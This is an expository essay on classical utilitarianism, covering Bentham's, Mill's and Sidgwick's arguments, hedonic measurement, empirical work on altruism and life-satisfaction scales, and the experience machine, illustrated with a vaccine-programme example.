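# Classical Utilitarianism: Pleasure, Impartiality, and Choice Under Known and Unknown Probabilities

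## The factual premises and the moral claims of classical utilitarianism

Classical utilitarianism is the theory that the right act in any situation is the one that produces the greatest total of pleasure minus pain, counting everyone equally. Three English philosophers gave the theory its classical form. Jeremy Bentham, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), proposed it largely as a test for laws and governments. John Stuart Mill, in *Utilitarianism* (1861), wrote a short defence of it for the general reader. Henry Sidgwick, in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874, seventh edition 1907), gave it its most careful treatment, though he left a problem at the end that he could not solve.

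Suppose one million people face a disease that will kill 1,000 of them without intervention, and each person is equally likely to be among the dead. The government can run only one of two programmes. Programme A, a vaccination campaign, will certainly save 900 of the 1,000. Programme B will save all 1,000 with probability 0.92 and will otherwise save nobody.

In the vaccine example, a utilitarian asks how each programme would affect everyone's pleasure and pain, including the survivors' later years, the grief of families and a million sore arms. Which people survive, who proposed the programme and whether the minister means well matter only if they change how people feel. To keep the arithmetic simple, we can count each life saved as one unit, representing all the well-being that depends on it. (Well-being is how well a life goes for the person living it, which classical utilitarians take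 to be pleasure minus pain.) Programme A is then worth 900 units. Programme B has a 92% chance of being worth 1,000 units and is otherwise worth nothing, so its average is 0.92 × 1,000 = 920. B has the higher average, but it takes a separate argument to show that the average should decide the choice.

### Four moral claims

This way of asking rests on four claims about what matters and what to do:

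1. Hedonism: pleasure is the only thing good in itself for anyone, and pain the only thing bad in itself.
2. Universality, or impartiality: an equal amount of well-being counts equally, whoever has it and wherever and whenever it occurs.
3. Summing: the value of an outcome is the total of the well-being in it.
4. Consequentialism: only the value of an act's consequences, compared with those of the alternatives, makes it right or wrong. Given the other claims, the right act is the one with the greatest sum.

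Many people have held some of these claims without the others. Quinton (1973), in *Utilitarian Ethics*, finds both hedonism and consequentialism in ancient Greek philosophy, but the Greeks who held them were asking how a man could secure his own happiness and gave only marginal attention to the happiness of people in general. G. E. Moore, a Cambridge philosopher and student of Sidgwick, judged acts by their results but ranked affection between people and the contemplation of beauty above pleasure. Quinton defines utilitarianism as hedonism plus consequentialism, so he does not count Moore as a utilitarian.

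Consequentialism needs more explanation than the others because early statements of it were loose. Bentham called an action conformable to utility when its tendency to increase the community's happiness exceeds its tendency to diminish it. Both vaccination programmes pass that test, but so would a programme that saved ten people. If every option does more harm than good, the test oddly makes them all wrong. It is also hard to apply to a government that does nothing, since inaction does not positively detract from anyone's happiness. Quinton discusses these cases and reports that most later utilitarians follow Moore in comparing each option with the alternatives. But if only the best available act is right, people act wrongly nearly all the time, because they seldom do the best thing open to them.

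Quinton also asks whether the consequences that count are the actual ones, the ones the agent intended, or the ones it was rational to expect. Suppose the government picks programme B and it fails, so a thousand people die, 900 of whom programme A would have saved. Judged by actual results, the choice was wrong, but it would have been right if B had succeeded, even though the ministry's reasoning would have been the same.

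### Four factual premises

The moral claims yield no verdict about any real case until someone adds facts. At a minimum a utilitarian needs these:

- Some beings feel pleasure and pain.
- These feelings have magnitudes, so that one pain can be worse than another, and by more or less.
- The magnitudes are comparable, both between different kinds of feeling and between different people.
- Acts affect the feelings in partly predictable ways.

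Few people doubt that some beings feel pleasure and pain, though which ones do is open to argument. Sidgwick believed that the utilitarian school generally counted all beings capable of pleasure and pain. Prediction is a matter of degree, and the figure of 0.92 for programme B summarizes the evidence from trials and past epidemics. Comparability is the least certain of the four premises. Warke (2000), in *A Reconstruction of Classical Utilitarianism*, argues that Bentham and Mill did not believe in a common unit of pleasure. On this reading, each type of pleasure and pain is a separate dimension of happiness, and people weigh these dimensions somewhat vaguely, so some pairs of options have no exact ranking even for a single person. If Warke is right, the arithmetic in the vaccine example is more exact than the founders would have endorsed.

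If one of these premises were false, pleasure could still matter and people could still count equally, but these moral claims would give less guidance. Someone who thought that no two people's pains were comparable could still accept utilitarianism in principle, but would have almost no use for it in practice.

### Why the facts do not entail the moral claims

A health minister could accept all of the facts, including the exact figure of 0.92, and still care only about his or her own pleasure. Such a minister would pick whichever programme made re-election more likely. People could call the choice vile, but the minister would have made no mistake about medicine or how anybody feels.

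A second minister grants the same facts and cares about equality. Suppose one policy would give 90 units of well-being to one person and 10 to another, while a rival policy would give 45 to each. A utilitarian prefers the total of 100. The second minister prefers the total of 90, and agrees with the utilitarian about every measurement. This minister may well be a hedonist, and counts each person equally. The disagreement is over summing alone, and no further measurement would end it. (The economist John Harsanyi later tried to derive the sum from assumptions about rational choice, but those include moral assumptions too.)

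The general point goes back to David Hume. Quinton quotes the passage in the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) where Hume remarks that writers on morals state what is the case and then, without warning, start stating what ought to be. Hume wanted a reason for the change. One can always make the argument valid by adding a premise, such as "whatever everyone desires is good". But that premise is itself a moral claim, and a person who doubted the conclusion can doubt the premise instead.

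Separating the factual premises from the moral claims shows what kind of argument could settle a dispute. Programme B saves more people on average than programme A if its chance of success is above 0.9, and fewer if it is below. Two utilitarian officials may therefore disagree about programme B because one thinks its chance of success is 0.85 and the other thinks it is above 0.9. Better data could bring them to agree, but it would not persuade the egoistic minister, whose disagreement is moral.

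Quinton observes that the classical utilitarians themselves took moral judgements to be a kind of factual statement, and that each of them made some attempt to connect the theory to human nature or to reason.

### Bentham's two masters

Bentham's *Introduction* opens by stating that nature has put mankind under "two sovereign masters", pain and pleasure, which both show what people ought to do and determine what they will do. The passage combines psychological hedonism, the factual claim that people are moved only by their own pleasure and pain, with a moral standard, which Bentham goes on to define by the happiness of everyone whose interest is in question.

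Bentham does not clearly offer the passage as a proof that the factual claim implies the moral one. A few pages later he writes that the principle of utility cannot be directly proved, because a chain of proofs must start somewhere, and that to give such a proof is "as impossible as it is needless." Read as a proof, the passage would fail, because it moves from what is to what ought to be, and from each person's own pleasure to everybody's.

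Bentham gives the doubter ten questions instead of a proof, and the most pointed of them pose a dilemma. If someone judges acts by their own feeling of approval, without regard to consequences, then either that feeling is the standard for everybody, which is despotic, or each person's feeling is their own standard, which leaves as many standards of right as there are people and no way to argue between them. This is a decent argument against anyone who rests morality on bare sentiment, but it is weaker against the minister who cares about equality, who has a public principle with definite content and can state it as plainly as Bentham states his. The doubter can also ask in return why Bentham's own approval of the general happiness is more than a sentiment.

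Bentham also replies that words like "ought" and "right" have a meaning only when they refer to conformity with utility. Sidgwick pointed out that if "right" means "conducive to the general happiness", then the principle that it is right to aim at the general happiness means that aiming at the general happiness is conducive to it. That is not quite a tautology, but it can hardly serve as the foundation of a moral system.

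Classical utilitarianism must also connect a person's own pleasure with everyone's. Bentham treats the community as a fictitious body and its interest as the sum of its members' interests. This defines "the interest of the community" but gives no member a reason to serve it. For that, Bentham relies on what he calls sanctions, the pains and pleasures that follow from conduct. Quinton lists them as the natural results of an act, the penalties of law, the opinion of neighbours, and the rewards and punishments of God. A legislator who arranges the penalties well can make the act that serves everyone also serve the agent.

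### Mill's proof

Mill comes closer to an argument, in a short chapter that has drawn objections ever since. He reasons that just as the only proof that an object is visible is that people see it, the only evidence that something is desirable is that people desire it. Each person desires his own happiness, so each person's happiness is a good to that person, and the general happiness is a good to "the aggregate of all persons." Mill concludes that happiness is one of the ends of conduct. To show that it is the only one, he argues that people never desire anything else. He grants that they want virtue, money, power and fame for their own sakes, but says that these things have then become parts of their happiness. People first want money as a means, for example, but through long association with the pleasures it buys, they become happy to have it and unhappy to lack it.

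The best-known objection is Moore's, from *Principia Ethica* (1903). "Visible" means "able to be seen", whereas "desirable", in the sense a moral theory needs, means "worth desiring". People desire many things that are not worth desiring. If Mill moves from "able to be desired" to "worth desiring" without noticing, his argument depends on an equivocation.

Mill's defenders have two different answers. Warke holds that by "desirable" Mill meant only "able to be desired", because in a classical utilitarian's world nothing has worth apart from some sentient being's enjoyment of it. That clears Mill of the pun, but it seems to me to concede too much, because if the word doesn't imply worth, the argument never reaches a conclusion about what anybody should do. The more common defence is that Mill was offering evidence. In his opening chapter he says that ultimate ends cannot be proved in the ordinary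 sense, but that in a wider sense of proof one may present considerations "capable of determining the intellect" to accept or reject a doctrine. On this reading, the fact that people everywhere want happiness for itself is a reason, short of proof, to think it worth wanting, since it would be strange to recommend as the end of life something no one had ever cared for.

Mill's step from each person's happiness to the general happiness has fared worse. Critics say it commits the fallacy of composition. Each runner in a race wants to win, but it does not follow that the runners as a group want everyone to win, or that any of them has a reason to help the others. Mill answered in a letter of 1868 that he had not meant that each person's happiness is a good to every other person, only that if A's happiness is a good, and B's, and C's, then the sum of these goods must be a good. This removes the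 fallacy, but it also shows that Mill was assuming universality, which the egoist denies, and summing, which the egalitarian denies.

The last step, that people desire nothing but happiness, is a psychological claim. Mill calls it a question of fact and experience, to be settled by observing oneself and others. A few lines later, he says that desiring a thing and finding it pleasant are the same fact under two names. Sidgwick objected that Mill cannot hold both views. If "pleasant" just means "attractive to the will", the claim is true by definition and needs no observation. If it means a kind of feeling, there is real doubt about whether people always aim at that feeling.

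### Do people desire only their own pleasure?

Psychological hedonism is a claim about ultimate desires, the things people want for their own sake. Psychological hedonists accept that people help each other, but they think the helpers ultimately want their own pleasure or relief. Psychological egoism is broader. *Relational Desires and Empirical Evidence against Psychological Egoism* (May, 2011) defines it, roughly, as the view that all intentional action is ultimately motivated by some kind of self-interest, which could include a desire for fame or wealth.

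Sidgwick rejected the hedonist's claim by examining ordinary desires. He thought that hunger is an impulse to eat food, and that the desire for the pleasure of eating is separate. This second desire is strong in the gourmand, who may even put off a meal to enjoy it more. Before a match, a player usually wants the excitement of the contest and has no great wish to win, but the excitement comes only if the player starts to care about winning. Someone who keeps attending to the pleasure "does not catch the full spirit of the chase", and so gets less pleasure from it. Sidgwick called this the fundamental paradox of hedonism.

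These are one man's observations of himself, and Mill observed the opposite in himself. Since the 1970s psychologists, most notably C. Daniel Batson and his collaborators, have looked for better evidence. Doris, Stich and colleagues (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, describe one of the central experiments, from 1981. Students watched a recording that they believed was a live broadcast of another student, Elaine, receiving electric shocks at random intervals while she worked on a task. Elaine was in fact an accomplice. After the second trial she explained that a childhood trauma had made her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the experimenter asked the watching student to take her place.

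Batson's team varied the consequences of refusing and the students' empathy for Elaine. Some students were told that they could leave if they refused, and others that they would have to watch eight more trials if they did. To raise empathy, the team had given some students a questionnaire that made Elaine's values and interests look very similar to their own, while others had read one that made her look very different.

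If leaving is easy, a person who helps only to end their own unpleasant feeling can be expected to leave instead, but leaving does nothing for a person who wants Elaine's suffering to stop. Among the students with low empathy, 18 percent offered to take the shocks when leaving was easy and 64 percent when it was hard, as a hedonist would expect. Among those with high empathy, the figures were 91 percent and 82 percent. Each of the four groups had only eleven students, so one student shifts a figure by nine points, but the gap between 18 and 91 is large. Batson reports in In-Mind's *Altruism* that more than half a dozen experiments built on this logic gave consistent results. When the experimenters described the shocks as clearly painful in one variation, even the high-empathy students followed the selfish pattern. That fits a real but limited concern for Elaine about as well as it fits egoism.

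An egoist could reply that people with strong empathy help because they expect to go on feeling bad if they leave. Eric Stocks and colleagues tested this in 2009 by varying how easily people thought they could put the victim out of their minds, and found that empathy was associated with helping even when forgetting seemed easy. Another possible reply is that people help because they fear what others will think. In 1986, Batson's group had students read notes from a lonely freshman and told some of them that nobody would learn whether they had offered her their company. High empathy led to more help whether or not others would know.

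Cialdini, Brown and colleagues (1997) acknowledged that the altruistic hypothesis had often survived such challenges, but suggested a different kind of explanation, that people help because they feel a sense of oneness with the victim, which makes helping a sort of self-help. They measured oneness by asking people to choose among seven pairs of circles with increasing overlap, and to rate how far they would use the word "we". In three studies, oneness, rather than empathy, accounted for the helping. Batson's team found faults in the method and ran two experiments without them, in which the effect of empathy returned. Doris and colleagues object on philosophical grounds that choosing a pair of overlapping circles hardly shows that someone believes two people are literally one.

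Small samples were a concern throughout the research on empathy and helping. In 2018, William McAuliffe and colleagues ran a preregistered study with 680 online participants and found clear support for the link between the two. This finding does not by itself settle what the helpers ultimately wanted.

Doris and colleagues conclude that altruism is still unproved. Many people believe that God sees what they do in secret, and no experiment has ruled out that they help to avoid divine punishment, which would be an egoistic motive. But people might also help to uphold a moral principle, to follow a norm of their culture, or from habit without any ultimate desire, and none of these is egoistic. Any of them would leave altruism unproved and also make psychological hedonism false as a universal claim, which it probably is on the present evidence.

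### What the theory loses, and what it would have lost

If so, Mill's argument from what people desire to hedonism fails, because it needs the premise that they desire nothing except happiness. The four moral claims are unaffected, because none of them is about motives. Pleasure might be the only thing good in itself even though people also want revenge, knowledge or the preservation of old paintings, just as health may be good for people who would rather smoke.

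Classical utilitarianism would be in more trouble if a strong form of psychological hedonism were true. Sidgwick quotes a late work in which Bentham says that every human being inevitably does, on every occasion, whatever seems to him at that moment to contribute most to his own greatest happiness. Someone who believed this about himself could not treat an impartial duty as something to act on. He could not treat selfishness as a duty either, because a duty must be a rule that one is able to break. Mill's version was looser. He allowed that people knowingly choose a nearer pleasure over a greater one, so what they do can differ from what they should do. Sidgwick notes that looser versions are also compatible with conscience, since a person may take pleasure in an act precisely because he judges it right.

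Quinton tries to save even the strong form by arguing that, in the sense that matters for duty, people can do whatever suitable inducements could get them to do. On this view, a selfish minister can choose programme B, because a large enough bonus for saving lives would get the minister to do so. This shows that selfish people could act as utilitarianism requires, but somebody has to set the bonus for the general good. If that person is as selfish as the minister, the same difficulty arises again. Utilitarians should therefore welcome Batson's results, because the theory asks for impartial concern and the results suggest that people can be concerned for others.

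### Sidgwick's axioms and the egoist

Having dropped psychological hedonism, Sidgwick looked for moral principles that are evident on reflection, as the axioms of mathematics seem to be. He warned that some apparent axioms are circular. For example, in the rule that we ought to give every man his own, "his own" turns out to mean what it is right for him to have. He thought a few abstract principles survive this test. What is right for me must be right for anyone relevantly like me in relevantly similar circumstances. A good that comes later in my life matters as much as an equal good that comes sooner. And, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than the equal good of another, so a rational being ought to aim at good in general. Together with a separate argument that pleasure is the only ultimate good, these principles yield utilitarianism.

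Sidgwick does not try to derive the moral claims from facts. He states universality, his principle about the good of individuals, outright and leaves readers to judge it. The weakness is that a thoughtful person can consider the principle and reject it. Sidgwick saw that its force against egoism depends on what the egoist asserts. An egoist who says "my happiness is good, absolutely and for the universe" must accept that another person's equal happiness is just as good. But the principle does not contradict an egoist who says only "I ought to pursue my own happiness." Sidgwick thought this second position fully rational, and he thought the difference between one person and another real and important enough to guide how someone lives.

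Mulgan, in the chapter *Classical Utilitarianism* of the textbook *Understanding Utilitarianism* (2007), illustrates the conflict with a choice about how to spend ten pounds. Spending it on a violent film would do most for my own happiness, but I could certainly find a use for it that would do more for happiness in general. Reason requires me to promote both my own happiness and everyone's, and it does not rank the two. Sidgwick named this the dualism of practical reason and regarded it as a failure of ethical theory, a much more serious problem than morality being hard.

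The conflict between self-interest and the general happiness would disappear only if each person's happiness matched the general happiness perfectly. Mulgan reviews the ways of achieving this that Sidgwick considered. A just God would ensure that doing one's duty was in one's interest, but Sidgwick could not establish that God exists, and he rejected Kant's suggestion that we may believe it because morality needs it. Mill hoped that social progress would bring people's interests closer together, but closer interests would still not match perfectly. The British followers of Hegel taught that separate persons are an illusion, but Sidgwick found their arguments too weak to outweigh the plain evidence that people's interests conflict. He eventually investigated ghosts, as a founder and the first president of the Society for Psychical Research, partly in the hope of finding evidence that people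 survive death and that their conduct is rewarded or punished afterwards.

### In what sense the moral part is an ideology

Some later utilitarians have stopped looking for a proof of the principle of utility. Quinton describes philosophers, including J. J. C. Smart, who treat the principle as a basic commitment that they are willing to make and recommend to others. This raises the suspicion that the moral half of the theory is an ideology.

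Utilitarianism has plainly been an ideology in one sense of the word, a set of ideas about how a society ought to run that a political movement acts on. Quinton begins his book by noting that "utilitarianism" can name a movement for legal, political and social reform in the first half of the nineteenth century, or the ideology of that movement, before he turns to the ethical theory. Bentham was happy to have written such an ideology. In a note of 1822 he recalled that Alexander Wedderburn, a law officer of the Crown, had called the principle of utility dangerous. Bentham agreed that it was dangerous to any government whose real object is the happiness of one man and a few favourites.

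People also use "ideology" as an accusation against a doctrine that its believers hold because it suits their interests, or that they protect from contrary evidence. The moral claims are not ideological in this sense merely because facts cannot prove them. By that standard, any view about how to treat other people would be an ideology, including egoism and egalitarianism. The accusation requires evidence about the believers, for instance that they present the four claims as results of science, which Bentham's talk of improving "moral science" somewhat encourages. The factual premises depend on evidence, so a utilitarian cannot defend them as moral commitments. If new trials put programme B's chance of success at 0.85, then B saves 850 people on average, and a utilitarian who goes by the average has to switch to programme A.

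## Deciding what to count: measuring pleasure and pain

If a ministry counts each life saved as one unit, as in the vaccine example, it has no way to weigh a life against, say, a million sore arms. That comparison requires putting very different feelings on a single scale. Bentham explained how he would do this in the short fourth chapter of his *Introduction*.

### Bentham's account

According to Bentham, the value of a pleasure or pain to the person who feels it depends on its intensity, duration, certainty and nearness in time. To judge the act that produces the feeling, he also considers fecundity, the chance that more feelings of the same kind will follow, and purity, the chance that feelings of the opposite kind will not. The pleasure of heavy drinking, for example, has low purity because a hangover is likely to follow. Finally, he considers extent, the number of people affected.

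Suppose a patient is deciding whether to have a treatment. It will certainly cause a pain of intensity 6 for two days and then nausea of intensity 2 for four days. In return, the patient escapes an ache of intensity 1 that would have lasted thirty days. Bentham's procedure has six steps:

1. Add up the pleasures that the act produces at once. Here there are none.
2. Add up the pains that it produces at once. The pain comes to 6 × 2 = 12.
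3. Add up the pleasures that come later. Bentham treats the avoidance of pain as an end alongside pleasure, so the ache that never happens belongs here, at 1 × 30 = 30.
4. Add up the pains that come later. The nausea comes to 2 × 4 = 8.
5. Subtract the pains from the pleasures. For this patient the balance is 30 − 12 − 8 = +10, so the treatment is worth having.
6. Do the same for every other person whose interests the act affects, and combine the results.

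Bentham never tells the reader to multiply intensity by duration, but that is the simplest way to carry out his instructions. Fecundity and purity don't need separate numbers, because steps 3 and 4 already count the later pleasures and pains. Adding up the later pleasures and then giving the act extra credit for its fecundity would count them twice.

Bentham expected people to keep these steps in view, not to go through them before every judgment. He also denied that the method was new, since buyers of land already paid more for an estate if they would hold it longer, more surely or sooner. But he admitted that buyers never considered how intense the pleasures of owning the estate would be, because that depended on what each owner did with it. The comparison therefore gives him the least support on intensity, which is the hardest circumstance to measure.

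### Nearness in time

If the thirty-day ache began in ten years instead of next week, it would count for less on Bentham's list. Sidgwick disagreed. One of his axioms is that "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now". The patient may die within ten years, or doctors may find a cure, and these are good reasons to give the ache less weight. But they concern its certainty, which Bentham lists separately. A later week can even matter more than an earlier one, if the person will by then have greater means or capacity for happiness.

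*Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development* observes that Sidgwick rejects this part of Bentham's view without argument. He treats the principle as an axiom, so he has little to say to someone who simply cares more about tomorrow than about next year. In his favor, a patient who discounts a pain because it is distant will think it worse when it arrives than when deciding, despite having learned nothing new about it.

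### Intensity, duration and the zero point

In the patient's sum, two days of pain at intensity 6 equal twelve days at intensity 1. Sidgwick thought that anyone who speaks of a greatest total must accept such exchanges. If one feeling is more intense than another by a definite ratio, the weaker one must at some point equal the stronger in amount if it is prolonged. Otherwise, the patient could not weigh two bad days against a month of mild discomfort. Sidgwick did allow that the smallest amount of one pleasure might outweigh any amount of another. That would only simplify the sum, since we could ignore the lesser pleasure whenever the greater was at stake.

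The figures 6, 2 and 1 are the patient's own reports. Suppose the true intensities are the squares of these numbers: 36, 4 and 1. The balance becomes 30 − 72 − 16 = −58, and the patient should refuse the treatment. The three feelings are in the same order in both versions, so the result depends on the size of the steps between the numbers as well as their order. Even raising the reports to the power of 1.3, instead of squaring them, takes the balance just below zero.

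The scale also needs a zero. Sidgwick called it the "hedonistic zero", the neutral feeling at which pleasure passes into pain. The patient's sum leaves out ordinary days, which treats them as zero, but Sidgwick thought that a healthy person's ordinary day is usually mildly pleasant. Suppose it is worth +1, and the six bad days come before the thirty. With the treatment, the 36 days total −12 − 8 + 30 = +10. Without it, they total 6 − 30 = −24. The treatment is now better by 34 instead of 10.

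The neutral point matters most when an act changes how long somebody lives. Ten extra days at level 4 on a scale from 0 to 10 make a life worse by 10 if the neutral point is 5, and better by 20 if it is 2. Counting every life saved by the vaccine as a gain assumes that each person's remaining years would be, on balance, above the neutral point.

The zero point between pleasure and pain is hard to find. Sidgwick reports that Plato suspected relief from pain is neutral and seems pleasant only by contrast. The patient's first day without nausea may feel wonderful for this reason. A hedonist can answer that a day that feels wonderful is wonderful, but the contrast may still distort how the patient compares that day with others. Sidgwick conceded that a scale measured from perfect indifference is "at best an ideal", though he thought we could roughly correct for errors whose causes we know.

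### Do reports of happiness have equal steps?

Surveys now ask people to rate their satisfaction with life from 0 to 10, and governments use the answers. Fabian et al. (2024) explain that the answers alone do not show whether the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 5 to 6. Changing the assumed sizes of the steps can reverse a finding, so that what seemed to make people happier now seems to make them less happy.

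Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, tried to measure how unequal the steps are. For a June 2026 revision of the paper, they surveyed 1,127 people in Britain and the United States. Each person answered the life-satisfaction question, then moved sliders along a line until the gaps matched how they had understood the numbers. The sliders started in random positions to avoid suggesting an answer. The researchers scored each person from 0, for equal steps, to 1, for a scale on which a single step covers the whole range. Among the 883 people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average was 0.174. About 36 percent said they had meant the steps to be equal, and very few scored above 0.5. Other methods, such as comparing people's ratings of their own height with their actual height, gave averages between 0.12 and 0.24.

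Kaiser and Lepinteur call this distortion mild, but it is about as large as the one that turned the patient's +10 into −58. On their index, squaring the numbers on a 0-to-10 scale gives a score of about 0.19, and raising them to the power of 1.3 gives about 0.08. The comparison is loose, since people distort their scales in different ways and the survey was about satisfaction with life, not pain.

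The same researchers recalculated more than 28,000 estimates from 73 published papers on well-being. About a quarter of the estimates could change sign under distortions of the size they had observed, but almost none of the statistically significant main findings could. The estimated sizes of trade-offs were much less robust. If the steps on the scale are equal, data on 1.2 million Americans imply that a person on the median income of $54,000 would need about $226,000 a year to make up for the unhappiness of unemployment. Allowing for a distortion of 0.2, the figure could be anywhere from $186,000 to $312,000.

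A utilitarian can be fairly confident, then, that unemployment makes people unhappy, but much less confident about how much of some other good would make up for it. Bentham's sums depend on knowing such trade-offs. The sliders tested only the spacing of the numbers, so the results do not show where on the scale a life stops being good for the person living it. Nor do they show whether your 6 means the same as mine.

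### Mill's higher pleasures

Mill thought utilitarians should consider the quality of pleasures as well as their quantity. He held that the pleasures of the intellect, the imagination and the moral sentiments are better, as pleasures, than those of mere sensation. By his test, one pleasure is superior in quality to another if people who know both place it so far above the other that they "would not resign it for any quantity" of the other.

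Critics soon replied that this abandons hedonism. Moore's objection in *Principia Ethica* amounts to a dilemma. If an hour of poetry is better than an hour in a hot bath because it is more pleasant, the two differ only in the quantity of pleasure. If it is better without being more pleasant, then something other than pleasure is good in itself.

Vergara (2011), in *Bentham and Mill on the “Quality” of Pleasures*, argues that the dispute between the two philosophers is largely imaginary. On this reading, Mill used "quality" to mean the features of a feeling other than its duration and intensity, which also help to make it pleasant. A quiet hour beside a stream can be more pleasant than a roller-coaster ride, although the ride is more intense. Mill was then objecting only that earlier utilitarians had recommended mental pleasures chiefly because these are lasting, safe and cheap, when they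 could also have said that they are more enjoyable.

Vergara also corrects a famous misquotation of Bentham, who wrote that, prejudice apart, push-pin (a children's game) is of equal value with music and poetry, and is more valuable if it gives more pleasure. Moore and many later writers instead quote him as saying that push-pin is "as good as poetry" if the two give the same quantity of pleasure. Bentham was discussing the value of pastimes to society, and pointed out that everybody can play push-pin while only a few people enjoy poetry. He also thought the arts had done good by giving idle and powerful men something to do besides make war.

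Vergara is convincing about the misquotation, and the reading of "quality" gives Mill a way out of Moore's dilemma. But Mill's phrase "any quantity" makes it harder to accept that he and Bentham barely differ. For Bentham, enough push-pin would outweigh any given amount of poetry. Mill seems to deny this, and although Sidgwick's allowance for overwhelming pleasures makes the denial consistent with hedonism, it is hard to believe of real pleasures. Vergara's example is that many people would not give up reading philosophy for any amount of coffee, but those people still interrupt their reading to make coffee. Refusing to lose a whole kind of pleasure for ever does not show that each hour of it outweighs any amount of another kind.

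### The experience machine

Mill and Bentham agreed that a life is good for the person living it only because of how it feels. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick asked readers to imagine a machine that could give them any experience they wanted. They would float in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains, believing they were writing a great novel or making a friend. In a 1989 version, they plug in for life and forget that they did, and everyone else may plug in too, so nobody needs them outside. If only feelings matter, plugging in is better for them. Nozick expected most people to refuse, and concluded that other things matter to us as well.

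The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* treats the argument from these refusals as an inference to the best explanation: many people care about reality for its own sake, and the best explanation is that it is worth caring about. The refusals do not strictly prove that reality is good for people, so hedonists have looked for other explanations.

De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the case. He asked three groups of 24 students to imagine learning that they had spent their whole lives so far inside a machine, and to say whether they wanted to unplug. One group read that in reality they were prisoners in a maximum-security prison, another that they were multimillionaire artists in Monaco, and the third read nothing about the life outside. In the prison group, 87 percent preferred to stay in the machine, and in the Monaco group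 50 percent did. (The encyclopedia's figure of only 13 percent choosing reality in the reversed case fits only the prison group.) De Brigard attributes the results to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are.

Reversing the case also reverses the bias, because the machine is now the status quo. Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether with a story about a stranger, Boris, who has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine, and he must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland 2017) reports that 16 percent of 79 people would have plugged into Nozick's machine, but 54.5 percent of 82 said that Boris should choose his. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) attributes about 16 points of the difference to clearing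 away irrelevant worries, 12 to choosing on behalf of a stranger and 12 to neutralizing the status quo, which means that status quo bias accounted for less than a third of the effect.

Weijers also ran two new surveys. Of 140 Americans who read a cleaned-up version of Nozick's case, 42 percent thought it best for themselves to accept a place in the machine. When another 101 read that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own, the figure rose to 68 percent. Weijers thinks the 42 percent result counts against Nozick's argument. The rise to 68 percent helps hedonists less than it appears to, because the machine would have supplied enhanced versions of everyone's friends, so people who stayed out to keep the real ones cared about something besides how friendship feels.

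Rowland objects that life in the machine is far more enjoyable in the Boris story. People who chose the machine may think that reality is good for Boris, but that so much pleasure is better. Rowland rewrote the story so that both lives would be equally happy, and 73 of 81 people said that Boris should choose reality. The survey did not let them answer that the lives were equally good, which the encyclopedia calls a serious flaw. But Rowland had asked for explanations, and only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. A better objection is that Boris gives up no happiness by choosing reality in this version, so even someone who was 99 percent sure of hedonism would choose it in case hedonism is false. The result shows that most people give reality some weight, but that weight could be very small.

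Hedonists have a reply to this as well. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suggest that we admire a life that contributes to the world, and mistake our admiration for a judgment about what is good for the person living it. A hedonist can add that people want many things that do them no good. But this second reply makes it harder to use Mill's evidence for hedonism, which was what people desire. A hedonist who relies on people's desire for happiness but dismisses their desire for reality has to show that only the second is a product of bias. The experiments show that bias explains much of the resistance to the machine, but not all of it.

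### Counting satisfied preferences instead

Some later utilitarians avoid the problem by counting satisfied preferences instead of pleasure. On this view, people are better off the more the world matches what they want, whether or not they feel any different. The machine would therefore be bad for most people, who want to live in reality, but good for the minority who want to plug in. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a happy businessman whose family and colleagues only pretend to love and respect him. A hedonist must say his life is as good for him as it would be if their affection were real. The preference view implies that he is worse off if he wants real affection, even if he never finds out that theirs is fake.

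Measurement changes too, because the patient no longer has to rate any feelings. If the patient, knowing all the facts, would rather have the ache than the treatment, then the ache is better for the patient, even if the intensities add up to +10 in the treatment's favour. But a choice between two options shows only which one a person prefers, so adding up preferences still requires a way to measure their strength.

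## Deciding whom to count: everyone equally, in one sum

The example of the patient weighing a painful treatment against a month of aching covered only one person's feelings. Bentham's last step is to repeat the weighing for everyone else the act affects and combine the results. Classical utilitarians combine them using universality, the principle that equal amounts of well-being have equal weight, no matter who has them. Suppose Ann has 7 units of well-being and Ben has 3 in one outcome, and their amounts are swapped in another. If nothing else differs, the two outcomes are equally good.

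### "Everybody to count for one"

In the last chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill explains this idea with what he calls Bentham's dictum, "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". The wording is probably Mill's own, but Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, points to a close match in a book by Bentham, the *Rationale of Judicial Evidence*, where each person in the country "tells for one" and nobody for more. Mill edited that book as a young man, so he may have been quoting from memory.

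Guidi's *Everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one* describes a fuller statement in a French manuscript Bentham wrote in 1789. Bentham imagines a benevolent being who takes an interest in a group of people and has no favourites among them. This being values one person's happiness no more than the equal happiness of another, and values a greater happiness more in proportion to its size. So Bentham was counting amounts of happiness, and people count equally because a unit of happiness is worth the same in any of them.

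Mill thought the dictum added nothing to the principle of utility. The philosopher Herbert Spencer had objected that the principle presupposes an equal right to happiness. Mill answered that it supposes only that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable, and that if there is any deeper assumption, it can only be that arithmetic applies to happiness as it does to other measurable quantities. That is a large assumption, and economists later attacked it.

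### Equal treatment and Kant's universal law

Utilitarians who count people equally will often treat them differently. If one dose of vaccine is left for either a twenty-year-old with sixty good years ahead or an eighty-year-old with eight, they will normally give it to the younger person. Sidgwick made the general point that Bentham's formula describes the end and leaves open which rules of conduct will best achieve it.

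Universality is also easy to confuse with Kant's test, which is to act only on a principle that you could will to become a universal law. Kant argued that making false promises fails this test, because if everyone in need of money made them, nobody would believe such promises. A utilitarian instead asks how a particular false promise would affect everyone's well-being, including through the damage to trust, and might approve of it if it saved a life.

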